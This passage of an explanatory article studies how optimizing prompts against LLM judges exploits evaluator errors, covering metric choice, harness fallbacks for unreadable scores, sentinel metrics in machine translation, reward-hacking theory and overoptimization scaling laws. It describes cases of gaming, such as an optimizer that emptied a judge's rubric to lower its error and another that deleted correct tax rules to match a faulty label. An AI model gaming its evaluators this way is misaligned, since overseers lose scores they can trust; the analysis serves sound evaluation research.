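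In one case from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled answers contained violations. One judge caught 76% of them and had an overall accuracy of 85%. Another caught only 57% but had an accuracy of 90%, because it raised fewer false alarms. A judge that never flagged anything would have been more accurate than either, at 91.7%. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75 for the second. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% when choosing by accuracy.

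They also reject kappa because, they argue, correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. LLM judges often lack a known true answer to be compared with. A model supplied most of the reference labels in Wahi's benchmark, and even expert graders disagree. Balanced accuracy also gives great weight to rare labels. In the example of 25 repositories, 20 of the judge's 35 percentage points come from two repositories that both it and the humans scored 5. An optimizer can therefore gain a lot by getting a few unusual items right, perhaps by luck. Subtracting a point from every score halves the typical error but barely changes balanced accuracy.

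Outside optimization, there is little need to choose a single measure of agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected coefficients, so that readers can tell real disagreement from the effect of skewed labels. An acceptance gate, however, has to turn whatever it measures into a decision to keep or reject.

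### Unreadable answers as part of the metric

All these formulas assume that the judge scored every item. When a score is missing, the harness's parser and error handling determine what enters the average, so they are part of the metric.

Suppose that an edit to the judge's prompt leaves 19 of its 25 answers unchanged but makes the other six unreadable, and that these are the six repositories where the judge was two points too generous. Before the edit the MAE was 0.96. Afterwards it depends on how the harness treats an unreadable answer:

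| Treatment of an unreadable answer | MAE with those 6 unreadable | MAE with all 25 unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Enter a 0 | 0.88 | 2.96 |
| Drop the item | 0.63 | undefined |
| Record the largest error possible on the scale | 1.28 | 2.92 |

Three of the four treatments reward the judge for failing on its hardest items. A fallback of 0 is one of them, which may be surprising because a 0 is a penalty in task optimization, where the score is a mark for somebody's work. In judge calibration, the score is a guess at a human label. If humans scored a repository 1 and the judge would have scored it 3, a fallback of 0 reduces the error. Entering a 0 stops the total collapse in Wahi's incident but not a partial collapse that happens to fall on bad code. To penalize failures under MAE, the harness has to record a large error directly. Under exact match, it can simply mark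 every unreadable answer as a mismatch, so no failure can raise the score.

Dropping items does the most damage in this example. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports the same weakness in machine translation evaluation. Evaluators calculated a correlation for each group of translations and averaged the results. If a scoring program gave every translation in a group the same score, the correlation was undefined and the evaluators left that group out. A program could therefore raise its average by giving tied scores in groups where its correlation was likely to be low. Dropping items is still defensible when the cause is unrelated to the prompt, such as a network failure, provided the harness compares both prompts on the same remaining items.

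Strict scoring can also cause errors. In the earlier case where Wahi's scoring script crashed on a correct list of findings, the harness kept running and recorded a pass rate of 0%, so the loop immediately restored the old prompt. This error is usually less harmful than giving respectable scores to missing answers, as the harness did in the rubric deletion, because the team loses an improvement rather than deploying a broken judge. But it still biases the search towards prompts that keep the old format, whether or not they grade better.

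A readable answer can also fail because of its form. Wahi's compliance suites check whether an agent quotes the right passage of a contract by comparing its quotation with the reviewer's. They divide the number of tokens the two quotations share by the number that appear in either, and the answer passes at 0.50 or above. If the reviewer marked 100 tokens and the agent quotes only the 45 that matter, the overlap is 0.45 and the answer fails, although a human reader would accept it. An optimizer could raise the pass rate by telling the agent to quote longer passages, without making it better at finding violations.

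### Sentinel metrics in machine translation

Machine translation researchers encountered a version of the constant judge before LLM judges were common. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition among automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. The organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with human scores, a procedure called meta-evaluation. Judge calibration relies on the same comparison.

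Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested the procedure with "sentinel" metrics that lacked information they needed. They trained three models to predict human scores: one from the source text alone, one from a human reference translation alone, and one from the candidate translation alone. The first two had no access to the translation they were scoring. The researchers then added all three to the 2023 competition.

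For Chinese to English, with all translations pooled into one correlation, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth and the reference-only sentinel fifth (metrics without a statistically significant difference share a rank). Both finished above COMET, a widely used trained metric, and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to grade translations and came seventh. This was possible because some texts are harder to translate than others. A model that has learned to give long or complicated sentences low scores will agree with human graders fairly often, even though it can't rank two translations of the same sentence.

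Grouping the translations by source sentence before calculating the correlations removed the advantage. Within each group, the source-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation the same score, and they dropped to the bottom. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge, rose from seventh to a tie for first. Its ranking therefore depended heavily on the choice of averaging method.

Perrella and colleagues also suspected that the leading metrics had learned the sentinels' shortcut. Scores from the top entry, XCOMET-Ensemble, correlated at 0.750 with the source-only sentinel and only 0.650 with human judgments. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the metric and the sentinel share a similar design and much of their training data.

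The 2023 competition's handling of ties allowed another distortion. One of its measures was a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicting that two translations are equally good. Because many metrics produce long decimals and almost never tie, the procedure counted score differences below a threshold as ties, choosing for each metric the threshold that maximized its accuracy on the test data. Perrella and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to GEMBA-MQM's whole-number scores. In a version of the test without pairs that humans had rated equal, the noisy copy ranked second and the original second to last. The noise carried no information about the translations, but it let the threshold remove ties that the original's coarse scale made unavoidable.

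Adding sentinels to the competition in 2024 did not by itself fix the statistics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) found that pooled correlation still ranked the source-only sentinel 13th and the reference-only one 15th among 26 metrics for English to German. The two sentinels, which declare every pair a tie, scored 0.429 on pairwise accuracy, while BLEU, for many years the field's standard metric, scored 0.431. Dilanni and Deutsch propose correlating the differences between translations of the same sentence, pooled over all sentences, and entering 0 wherever the correlation is undefined. Both sentinels score 0 and come last under this statistic, but a single extreme score can distort it.

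*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite English texts to make them harder to translate. One version earned its reward from a scorer of this kind, a source-only model also called Sentinel, which estimates difficulty without translating anything. Another version's reward was based on the estimated quality of actual translations. The version trained on Sentinel achieved the best Sentinel score, and its texts became much harder to read, with a standard readability index rising from 3.5 to 21.6. Yet the estimated quality of their translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66, while it fell to 0.48 for the version rewarded on actual translations. That comparison favors the second version, which trained on the same kind of estimate, but human graders confirmed that its rewrites led to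 worse translations. The Sentinel-trained model had learned what difficult text usually looks like, but its reward never required the text to be difficult to translate.

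## Why repeated selection finds an evaluator's errors

Most of the edits an optimizer proposes are nothing like the one that emptied the rubric. But the optimizer tries many edits and keeps those with the best scores, so an evaluator error that very few edits trigger can still determine the outcome of a long search.

### Rare errors in a long search

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 2% of proposed edits break the rubric in a way that scores well. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ does this is $1 - 0.98^N$, which is about 64% for 50 proposals and 98% for 200. If the rate is 0.5%, the chances are about 22% and 63%.

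When an optimizer keeps only the best-scoring of 50 proposals, a single broken edit can determine the result, even though it would hardly change the average score. If the broken edit lowers the mean absolute error (MAE) by 0.04 and the best legitimate edit lowers it by 0.03, the optimizer keeps the broken one. That edit is then hard to remove. In the repository case, restoring the original rubric would have raised the MAE from 0.92 back to 0.96, so the gate would have rejected the repair.

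How long an error can mislead the optimizer depends on the error. Emptying the rubric gives a fixed MAE of 0.92, so the optimizer stops selecting it once a judge with a working rubric has a lower MAE. Other errors improve the score of any prompt that triggers them, and these matter more as real improvements become harder to find. In Wahi's later campaign, the best of the four content edits gained 0.04, so a spurious gain of 0.05 would have beaten all of them.

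In practice, proposals aren't independent, because optimizers such as GEPA write new prompts from earlier high-scoring ones. One successful exploit can therefore lead to similar ones.

Wahi describes the general effect as gradient ascent on the evaluator's error, though an optimizer can produce it just by keeping whichever version scores higher. In one of Wahi's contract suites, a faulty label marked an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The optimizer treated the agent's correct objection as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the same label would only have caused one correct answer to be marked wrong.

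### Noise and systematic error

Selection inflates scores even when no edit degrades the judge. Suppose 50 edits leave a judge no better or worse, but its measured MAE varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of the 50 will appear to lower the MAE by about 0.045, slightly more than the gain from deleting the rubric.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a gain is real. Let $X$ be true quality, $Z$ independent noise, and $\hat X = X + Z$ the measured score. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of a candidate with score $\hat x$ is

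$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = E[X] + (\hat x - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise averages zero and has the same variance as true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. When the noise has three times that variance, a quarter is real. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error makes the real gain smaller than the scores suggest but doesn't make the search's results worse.

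Rerunning the evaluation on the winner exposes noise, because the part of the gain that came from luck disappears. It would not have exposed the rubric deletion, since a judge whose answers all become 3s gets the same MAE on every run. More careful measurement would even have made the emptied prompt more likely to win, because its small advantage would have been detected more reliably.

Gao and colleagues call the loss from noise regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates. In another type, extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary candidates fails for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a scorer that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it beyond that point. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that one can't identify the type from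 the symptom alone. For the deleted rubric, the harness code provides the other evidence needed to identify it.

### True reward, proxy reward and the gap

A second paper by Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts the problem in general terms. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each output $y$ for an input $x$. A language model with particular weights and a particular prompt is one example. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward for an output and $\hat R(x,y)$ the proxy reward that the optimizer uses. Their expected values are

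$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat R(x,y)]$$

and the gap between them is $g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$. Overoptimization occurs when a change from an old policy to a new one lowers the true reward while raising the proxy:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) < J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \quad\text{while}\quad \hat J(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat J(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

For the repository judge, $\hat J$ is the negative of the MAE, and it rose from −0.96 to −0.92. Whether $J$ fell depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted scores close to an expert's on average, a judge that always gives a 3 might have been better than the original. If they wanted the judge to rank the better of two repositories first, $J$ fell to zero, because a judge that gives every repository the same score never does this.

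Wahi notes that this event doesn't cover every case of reward hacking. An exploit can raise the proxy reward and leave true quality unchanged, or be present before optimization starts. The size of the gap also depends on the units of the two rewards, so Wahi suggests reporting both rewards and how much the gap has grown since the starting policy.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an overoptimization step is possible at all, regardless of whether a search takes it. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

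$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

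Few proxies pass this test when the set of policies is rich enough. Suppose that the true reward and the proxy agree on which policy is best and which is worst, and that a system can choose randomly between those two. Suppose also that a third policy has the same true reward as a mixture that uses the best policy 60% of the time, but the same proxy reward as one that uses it 80% of the time. A mixture that uses the best policy 70% of the time has a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that can't be mixed this way, and show that considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward doesn't help.

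There are two exceptions. A reward that is the same for every policy is unhackable by this definition, but a coding assistant could learn nothing from a judge that always gives the same score. With a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. The set of prompts of limited length is finite, but the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular metric is safe for them.

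Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that no search would find, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They cite experiments with hand-built proxies in which optimization led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the search could end with a worse system than it started with.

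### Harmless and exploitable errors

If $\hat R = R + c$, with the same constant $c$ for every output, the proxy is wrong everywhere but ranks all policies correctly. A judge that scores every program exactly one point too high would still select the best coding assistant. On a five-point scale, however, scores are capped at 5, so work that deserves a 4 and work that deserves a 5 both get a 5. In judge calibration, even a constant offset matters because the metric measures distance from the labels.

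To be exploitable, an error has to favor some candidates over others, and the search has to be able to reach the ones it favors. Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
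| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while Proxy B overrates the most common one. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ outputs from the model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Wahi's probabilities give these averages:

| Samples drawn, $n$ | Proxy A | True reward under A | Proxy B | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
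| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under Proxy A, true reward more than doubles before it falls. A team that stopped testing at eight samples would have good reason to trust the proxy, because the misjudged outputs are too rare to matter until more samples are drawn. Under Proxy B, selecting the best of even two samples lowers true reward.

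*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods, including best-of-$n$. Wahi reads its analysis as allowing four patterns, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline then improvement. A proxy whose error is a constant offset produces no decline, which supports Wahi's more cautious reading.

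### Weights, samples and prompts

Wahi's main comparison is between three ways of using feedback to change what a system produces:

| | Training weights | Selecting samples | Editing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which of several outputs the system returns | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| Where the change persists | In the model | Nowhere, unless developers also tune the selection procedure | In a text that later inputs share |
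| Usual limit | Computing time, or a penalty on changed behavior | Number of samples | Number or length of edits |
| What a reviewer can read | Very little | The candidates and their scores | The whole edit |

Selection can return only outputs the model already produces. If an exploit appears once in a million outputs, a search needs about 700,000 samples for a 50% chance of finding it. Training or a single added instruction can make the same exploit common. Reviewers can read the instruction before it takes effect, but they may not foresee how the model will respond to it.

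For best-of-$n$, there is a simple limit on how far selection can move a system from its starting behavior. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $q$ and an original distribution $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ favors outputs that were unlikely under $p$.

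Now rank the original outputs by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share that scores below a given output. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ must all score lower. If no two outputs tie, the divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

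*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this value is an upper bound for language models, whose outputs are discrete. The bound is about 1.2 for eight samples and 3.6 for a hundred, and it grows without limit as $n$ increases.

The method that moves a system least is not necessarily the safest, as the five outputs show. With eight samples, selection under Proxy A moves the system a distance of 1.11 and more than doubles its true reward. Selection under Proxy B can never move it farther than 0.69, because the favored output already had half the probability, yet the true reward falls to zero. Wahi proves the same point with a case in which the largest available shift for one set of policies is about twenty times that for another, but the set with the smaller maximum shift has the larger possible gap.

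Distance does limit how quickly the gap can grow. If the proxy's error $\hat R - R$ always lies within a range of width $W$, then at a divergence of $d$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)| \le W\sqrt{d/2}$$

When both rewards range from 0 to 1, $W$ is at most 2, so at a divergence of 0.02 the gap can change by at most 0.2. Limiting the number of edits does not guarantee this, because one edit can replace a whole rubric.

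The acceptance gate in judge calibration is a form of best-of-$n$ selection applied to prompts. Choosing the best of 50 independent proposals shifts the distribution of prompts by a KL divergence of at most 2.93 nats, but this doesn't limit how differently the judge behaves under the chosen prompt. A similar problem arises when a team edits a model's prompt and then selects among its samples, because the best-of-$n$ bound measures distance only from the model with the edited prompt. That model may already produce the exploit far more often than it did with the original prompt.

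Wahi also shows that if training can reproduce every behavior that a family of prompts can elicit, the largest possible gap from training is at least as large as the largest possible gap from those prompts. The result doesn't determine what either method will find in practice, so a prompt optimizer might still find an exploit that a training run misses.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose, attributes reward hacking to three forces. The first is compression. People judge an answer by many features, including its truthfulness, tone and safety. If $z$ stands for all of these, an evaluator reduces them to a single score:

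$$e(x,y) = C(z;\,x,y)$$

Different behaviors can receive the same score, as when a grader gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated one. In amplification, the search favors whichever of these behaviors is easiest to produce. In co-adaptation, developers revise the evaluator as the system changes, and the two end up with the same blind spots.

Compression and amplification describe the rubric deletion fairly well. The MAE reduced a judge's pattern of grading to one number, and an empty prompt was an easy way to improve that number. Co-adaptation did not occur, because the labels, metric and harness stayed fixed. It would matter if a team repaired the fallback and resumed the search, because the search would then respond to the repaired harness.

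Wang and colleagues also sort exploits into four levels. A system can exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts that look like sound reasoning, manipulate the judge, or tamper with tests and logs. The rubric deletion doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because it exploited the code around the judge without altering that code.

The hypothesis is more useful for organizing known cases than for predicting new ones. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimizing under such compression. That is too strong because, as Wahi points out, a single number can preserve exactly the ranking that a task requires. Compression also seems the wrong word for an invented score of 3, which doesn't summarize anything about the work. Wahi avoids this problem by counting both misjudgments and whatever the score leaves out as proxy error.

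### Overoptimization of reward models

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from reward models, neural networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

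With $d$ now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues associate $\alpha$ with the gain that remains after accounting for noise, and $\beta$ mainly with the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach similar results, so they advised against comparing methods by distance, four years before Wahi's counterexample.

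"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold model in place of human judges, and the researchers thought their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The paper's smooth curves describe a learned scorer that gradually becomes less reliable, and a parser that stops working altogether may not produce a curve of that shape.

Later work found overoptimization in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline, although these experiments used GPT-4's verdicts to measure true quality. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as best-of-$n$ drew more samples. With a more pessimistic selection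 rule, accuracy kept rising over the same range, so at least some of the decline is avoidable.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ preference comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

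Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization has little left to gain and risks exploiting the proxy. The experiments tested the dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. In the main experiment, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for the exact formula.

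By that formula, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues could also stop each search where the gold score peaked, but a developer who sees only the proxy score can't.

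## Rubric edits that look sound and still make the judge worse

An emptied rubric is obviously wrong to anyone who reads the prompt, but other harmful edits leave a complete rubric with rules that an expert might approve. Reading the rubric is a poor test of the judge in these cases, because the judge may not apply the rules as written, and a sensible rule can still make the grading worse.

### How weakly a rubric can bind a judge

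One way to test whether a judge uses a criterion is to reverse it and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. Two models, Gemma and LLaMA, supplied the answers. A third, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to require the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then graded the same answer under the original criterion and the reversed one. The researchers expected the verdict to flip every time.

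| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Even the flips are weak evidence that the judge responded to the reversals. For Gemma's answers, it marked the criterion as satisfied in 13.3% of cases under one version and 5.1% under the other. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would differ in 17.0% of cases, which is almost exactly the observed rate. For LLaMA's answers, the same calculation gives an expected difference of 32.7%.

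Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, however. For example, if a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and its reversal requires an incorrect dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. How often this happened depends on the answers, so inspecting the criteria alone would not reveal it.

A companion experiment avoids the problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge graded both answers correctly in 37.7% and both incorrectly in 17.8%. It passed 59% of the answers that should have passed and 40% of those that should have failed, so its Youden's $J$ was only about 0.20.

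Both experiments used a single small judge with random sampling on, which adds noise to the verdicts. Larger judges may follow criteria much better. The results show only that a rubric can have very little influence on a judge that appears to be applying it.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. It reached a balanced accuracy between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. This may simply be because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but a judge this predictable could give much the same verdicts while making little use of the answers.

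### Six rounds of rewriting

A judge can also understand the work and still misjudge its quality. One library in Wahi's benchmark contained production passwords and code that caught every error and silently discarded it. The judge gave the library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to look more carefully would not have helped, because it had found the relevant code and described it accurately enough.

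The calibration campaign on the 54 repositories tried to correct such errors through the prompt. The number of matches in this table follows from the published percentages:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Matches out of 54 | EM | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to curb leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
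| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The changes in rounds 2 to 5 were reasonable. A service that leaks memory should not get a 4 for robustness, and capping its score is an obvious fix. Yet after four rounds the judge matched two fewer labels than at the start. That loss is too small to show that the new rules did harm, since rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved Wahi's results by up to one case, but the four rounds brought no clear improvement either. Round 4 had a slightly lower mean absolute error (MAE) than the original prompt but one fewer exact match, so whether it passed a gate would have depended on the metric.

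Round 6 changed only the order of the judge's output, putting its reasons before its score. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it and may only rationalize it. With the new order, exact match (EM) rose to 51.9%.

Wahi emphasizes that this was 9.3 percentage points above the previous round, but it was only 5.6 points above the original prompt, a difference of three repositories. Even if three repositories improved and none got worse, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four. The fall in MAE from 0.67 to 0.57 supports the improvement, but both figures come from single runs. No round tested the new order with the original rubric, so it is unclear whether the rules added in earlier rounds helped or hurt the judge.

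Asking a judge for its reasons before its verdict doesn't always produce better grades. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared six versions of each rubric using a panel of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5. HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, produced the least agreement with physicians. Its macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both verdicts equal weight, was 0.062 lower than with the benchmark's original guideline and no explanation. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the order of the output may not be the cause.

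That study mainly tested whether clearer wording improves a rubric. A model split each rubric into separate clauses, and the researchers identified the ones on which the five judges disagreed most. The model then rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, sometimes adding examples, as a careful engineer might do when several judges interpret a rubric differently. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

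On a benchmark of news summaries, the rewrites increased the judges' agreement with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several graders and corrects for chance, rose by 0.069. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the estimated difference in rank correlation was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, macro F1 fell by 0.023, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

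Han and Kim chose the clauses without human labels, so their procedure did not optimize for human agreement. But an optimizer that used agreement among judges as its proxy score would have accepted the rewrites on the news summaries. On all three benchmarks, human agreement was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the comparison clauses, though none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

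### Small samples and wrong labels

Some edits raise a judge's agreement with the labels only on the items that the developers used to tune it. Wahi tuned the repository judge's prompt on 15 repositories until the judge matched 80% of the human scores. With the same prompt, the judge matched 51.9% of the labels on all 54 repositories.

If the 15 repositories are part of the 54, as Wahi's description of the benchmark suggests, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar repositories is even larger. The judge matched 12 of the 15 labels in the tuning subset and 28 of the 54 overall. If it gave the same scores in both evaluations, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because human experts scored the 15 repositories and a model labelled the rest. The paper also once describes the subset as having 10 cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

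A sample of 15 is too small to distinguish good prompts from lucky ones. A prompt that would match 52% of labels in the long run has about a 2.5% chance of matching at least 12 out of 15 (80%). If an optimizer tried 50 such prompts and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 72%. The real chance is lower because the prompts resemble each other and are scored on the same 15 items. Still, an optimizer that keeps the best of many prompts can easily report 80% agreement without having improved the judge.

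*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the same problem in prompt optimization generally, where, with little data, overfitting is common and the measured score can be an unreliable guide to performance on new cases. Small samples are still normal in practice. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, the developers checked their judge on only ten samples. Its improvement on one grading dimension, completeness, was a drop from seven one-step disagreements with the human scores to five.

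Overfitting is sometimes visible in a rule's wording, for instance when a new rule mentions a company that appears in only one test case, but often it is not. Suppose an optimizer adds a limit on contract length. The rule is sound if the limit comes from a published standard that applies to every contract of that type. If the optimizer chose the limit because three failing test cases happened to exceed it, the rule may be wrong for the next contract. Wahi points out that the two rules can have identical wording, so a reviewer needs to know where the limit came from.

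If a label is wrong, even a rule that is correct for every contract can lower the score. A wrong label caused the loss of the tax rules in one of Wahi's contract suites. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as violations or not, and a program converted their feedback into reference labels. If a particular string was missing from the accompanying data, the program recorded that there was no violation, even when the reviewer's comment clearly described one. Like the fallback score of 3, this default turned missing information into an ordinary-looking value. The program therefore labelled the agreement without the required tax clauses as compliant, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt because they had led the agent to object.

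This happened in task optimization, but it can also happen in judge calibration. If the labels are wrong, an optimizer can raise agreement by teaching the judge to repeat their errors. A more capable judge would not have saved the tax rules, since this one applied the label correctly. A holdout would not have saved them either if the same program had produced its labels and made the same mistake in similar cases. Wahi doesn't report how many labels the program inverted or how much worse the agent became at its work.

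Such errors matter more in small suites. Wahi's compliance suites contain between 9 and 19 cases, so one wrong label can change a pass rate by 5 to 11 percentage points. An edit that satisfies the wrong label can therefore outscore one that modestly improves the judge.

### Rubric-induced preference drift

Even with correct labels and a large sample, a rubric can work well on the data that developers check and badly on the data where they use it. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call this rubric-induced preference drift. They study judges that read two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Let $\mathrm{Agr}(R; D)$ be the share of pairs in dataset $D$ for which a judge with rubric $R$ makes the same choice as the reference label. An edit from $R$ to $R'$ causes drift if

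$$\mathrm{Agr}(R'; D_{\text{bench}}) \ge \mathrm{Agr}(R; D_{\text{bench}}) - \epsilon$$

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R'; D_{\text{target}}) < \mathrm{Agr}(R; D_{\text{target}}) - \tau$$

Here $D_{\text{bench}}$ is the benchmark developers use to approve the rubric, and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the domain where they then apply it. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is a small loss they would accept on the benchmark, and the margin $\tau$ is the size of the fall that counts as drift.

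Fresh cases from the repository benchmark would expose overfitting, because a judge overfitted to 15 repositories does worse on other repositories of the same kind. They may not expose drift, because the judge can do as well on them as before and get worse only in the other domain.

In one experiment, Ding and colleagues optimized rubrics only for benchmark accuracy, as in ordinary judge calibration. They then tested the judge, Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 new pairs from the benchmark and 1,000 from another domain. Each cell below gives accuracy with the original rubric, then with the optimized one.

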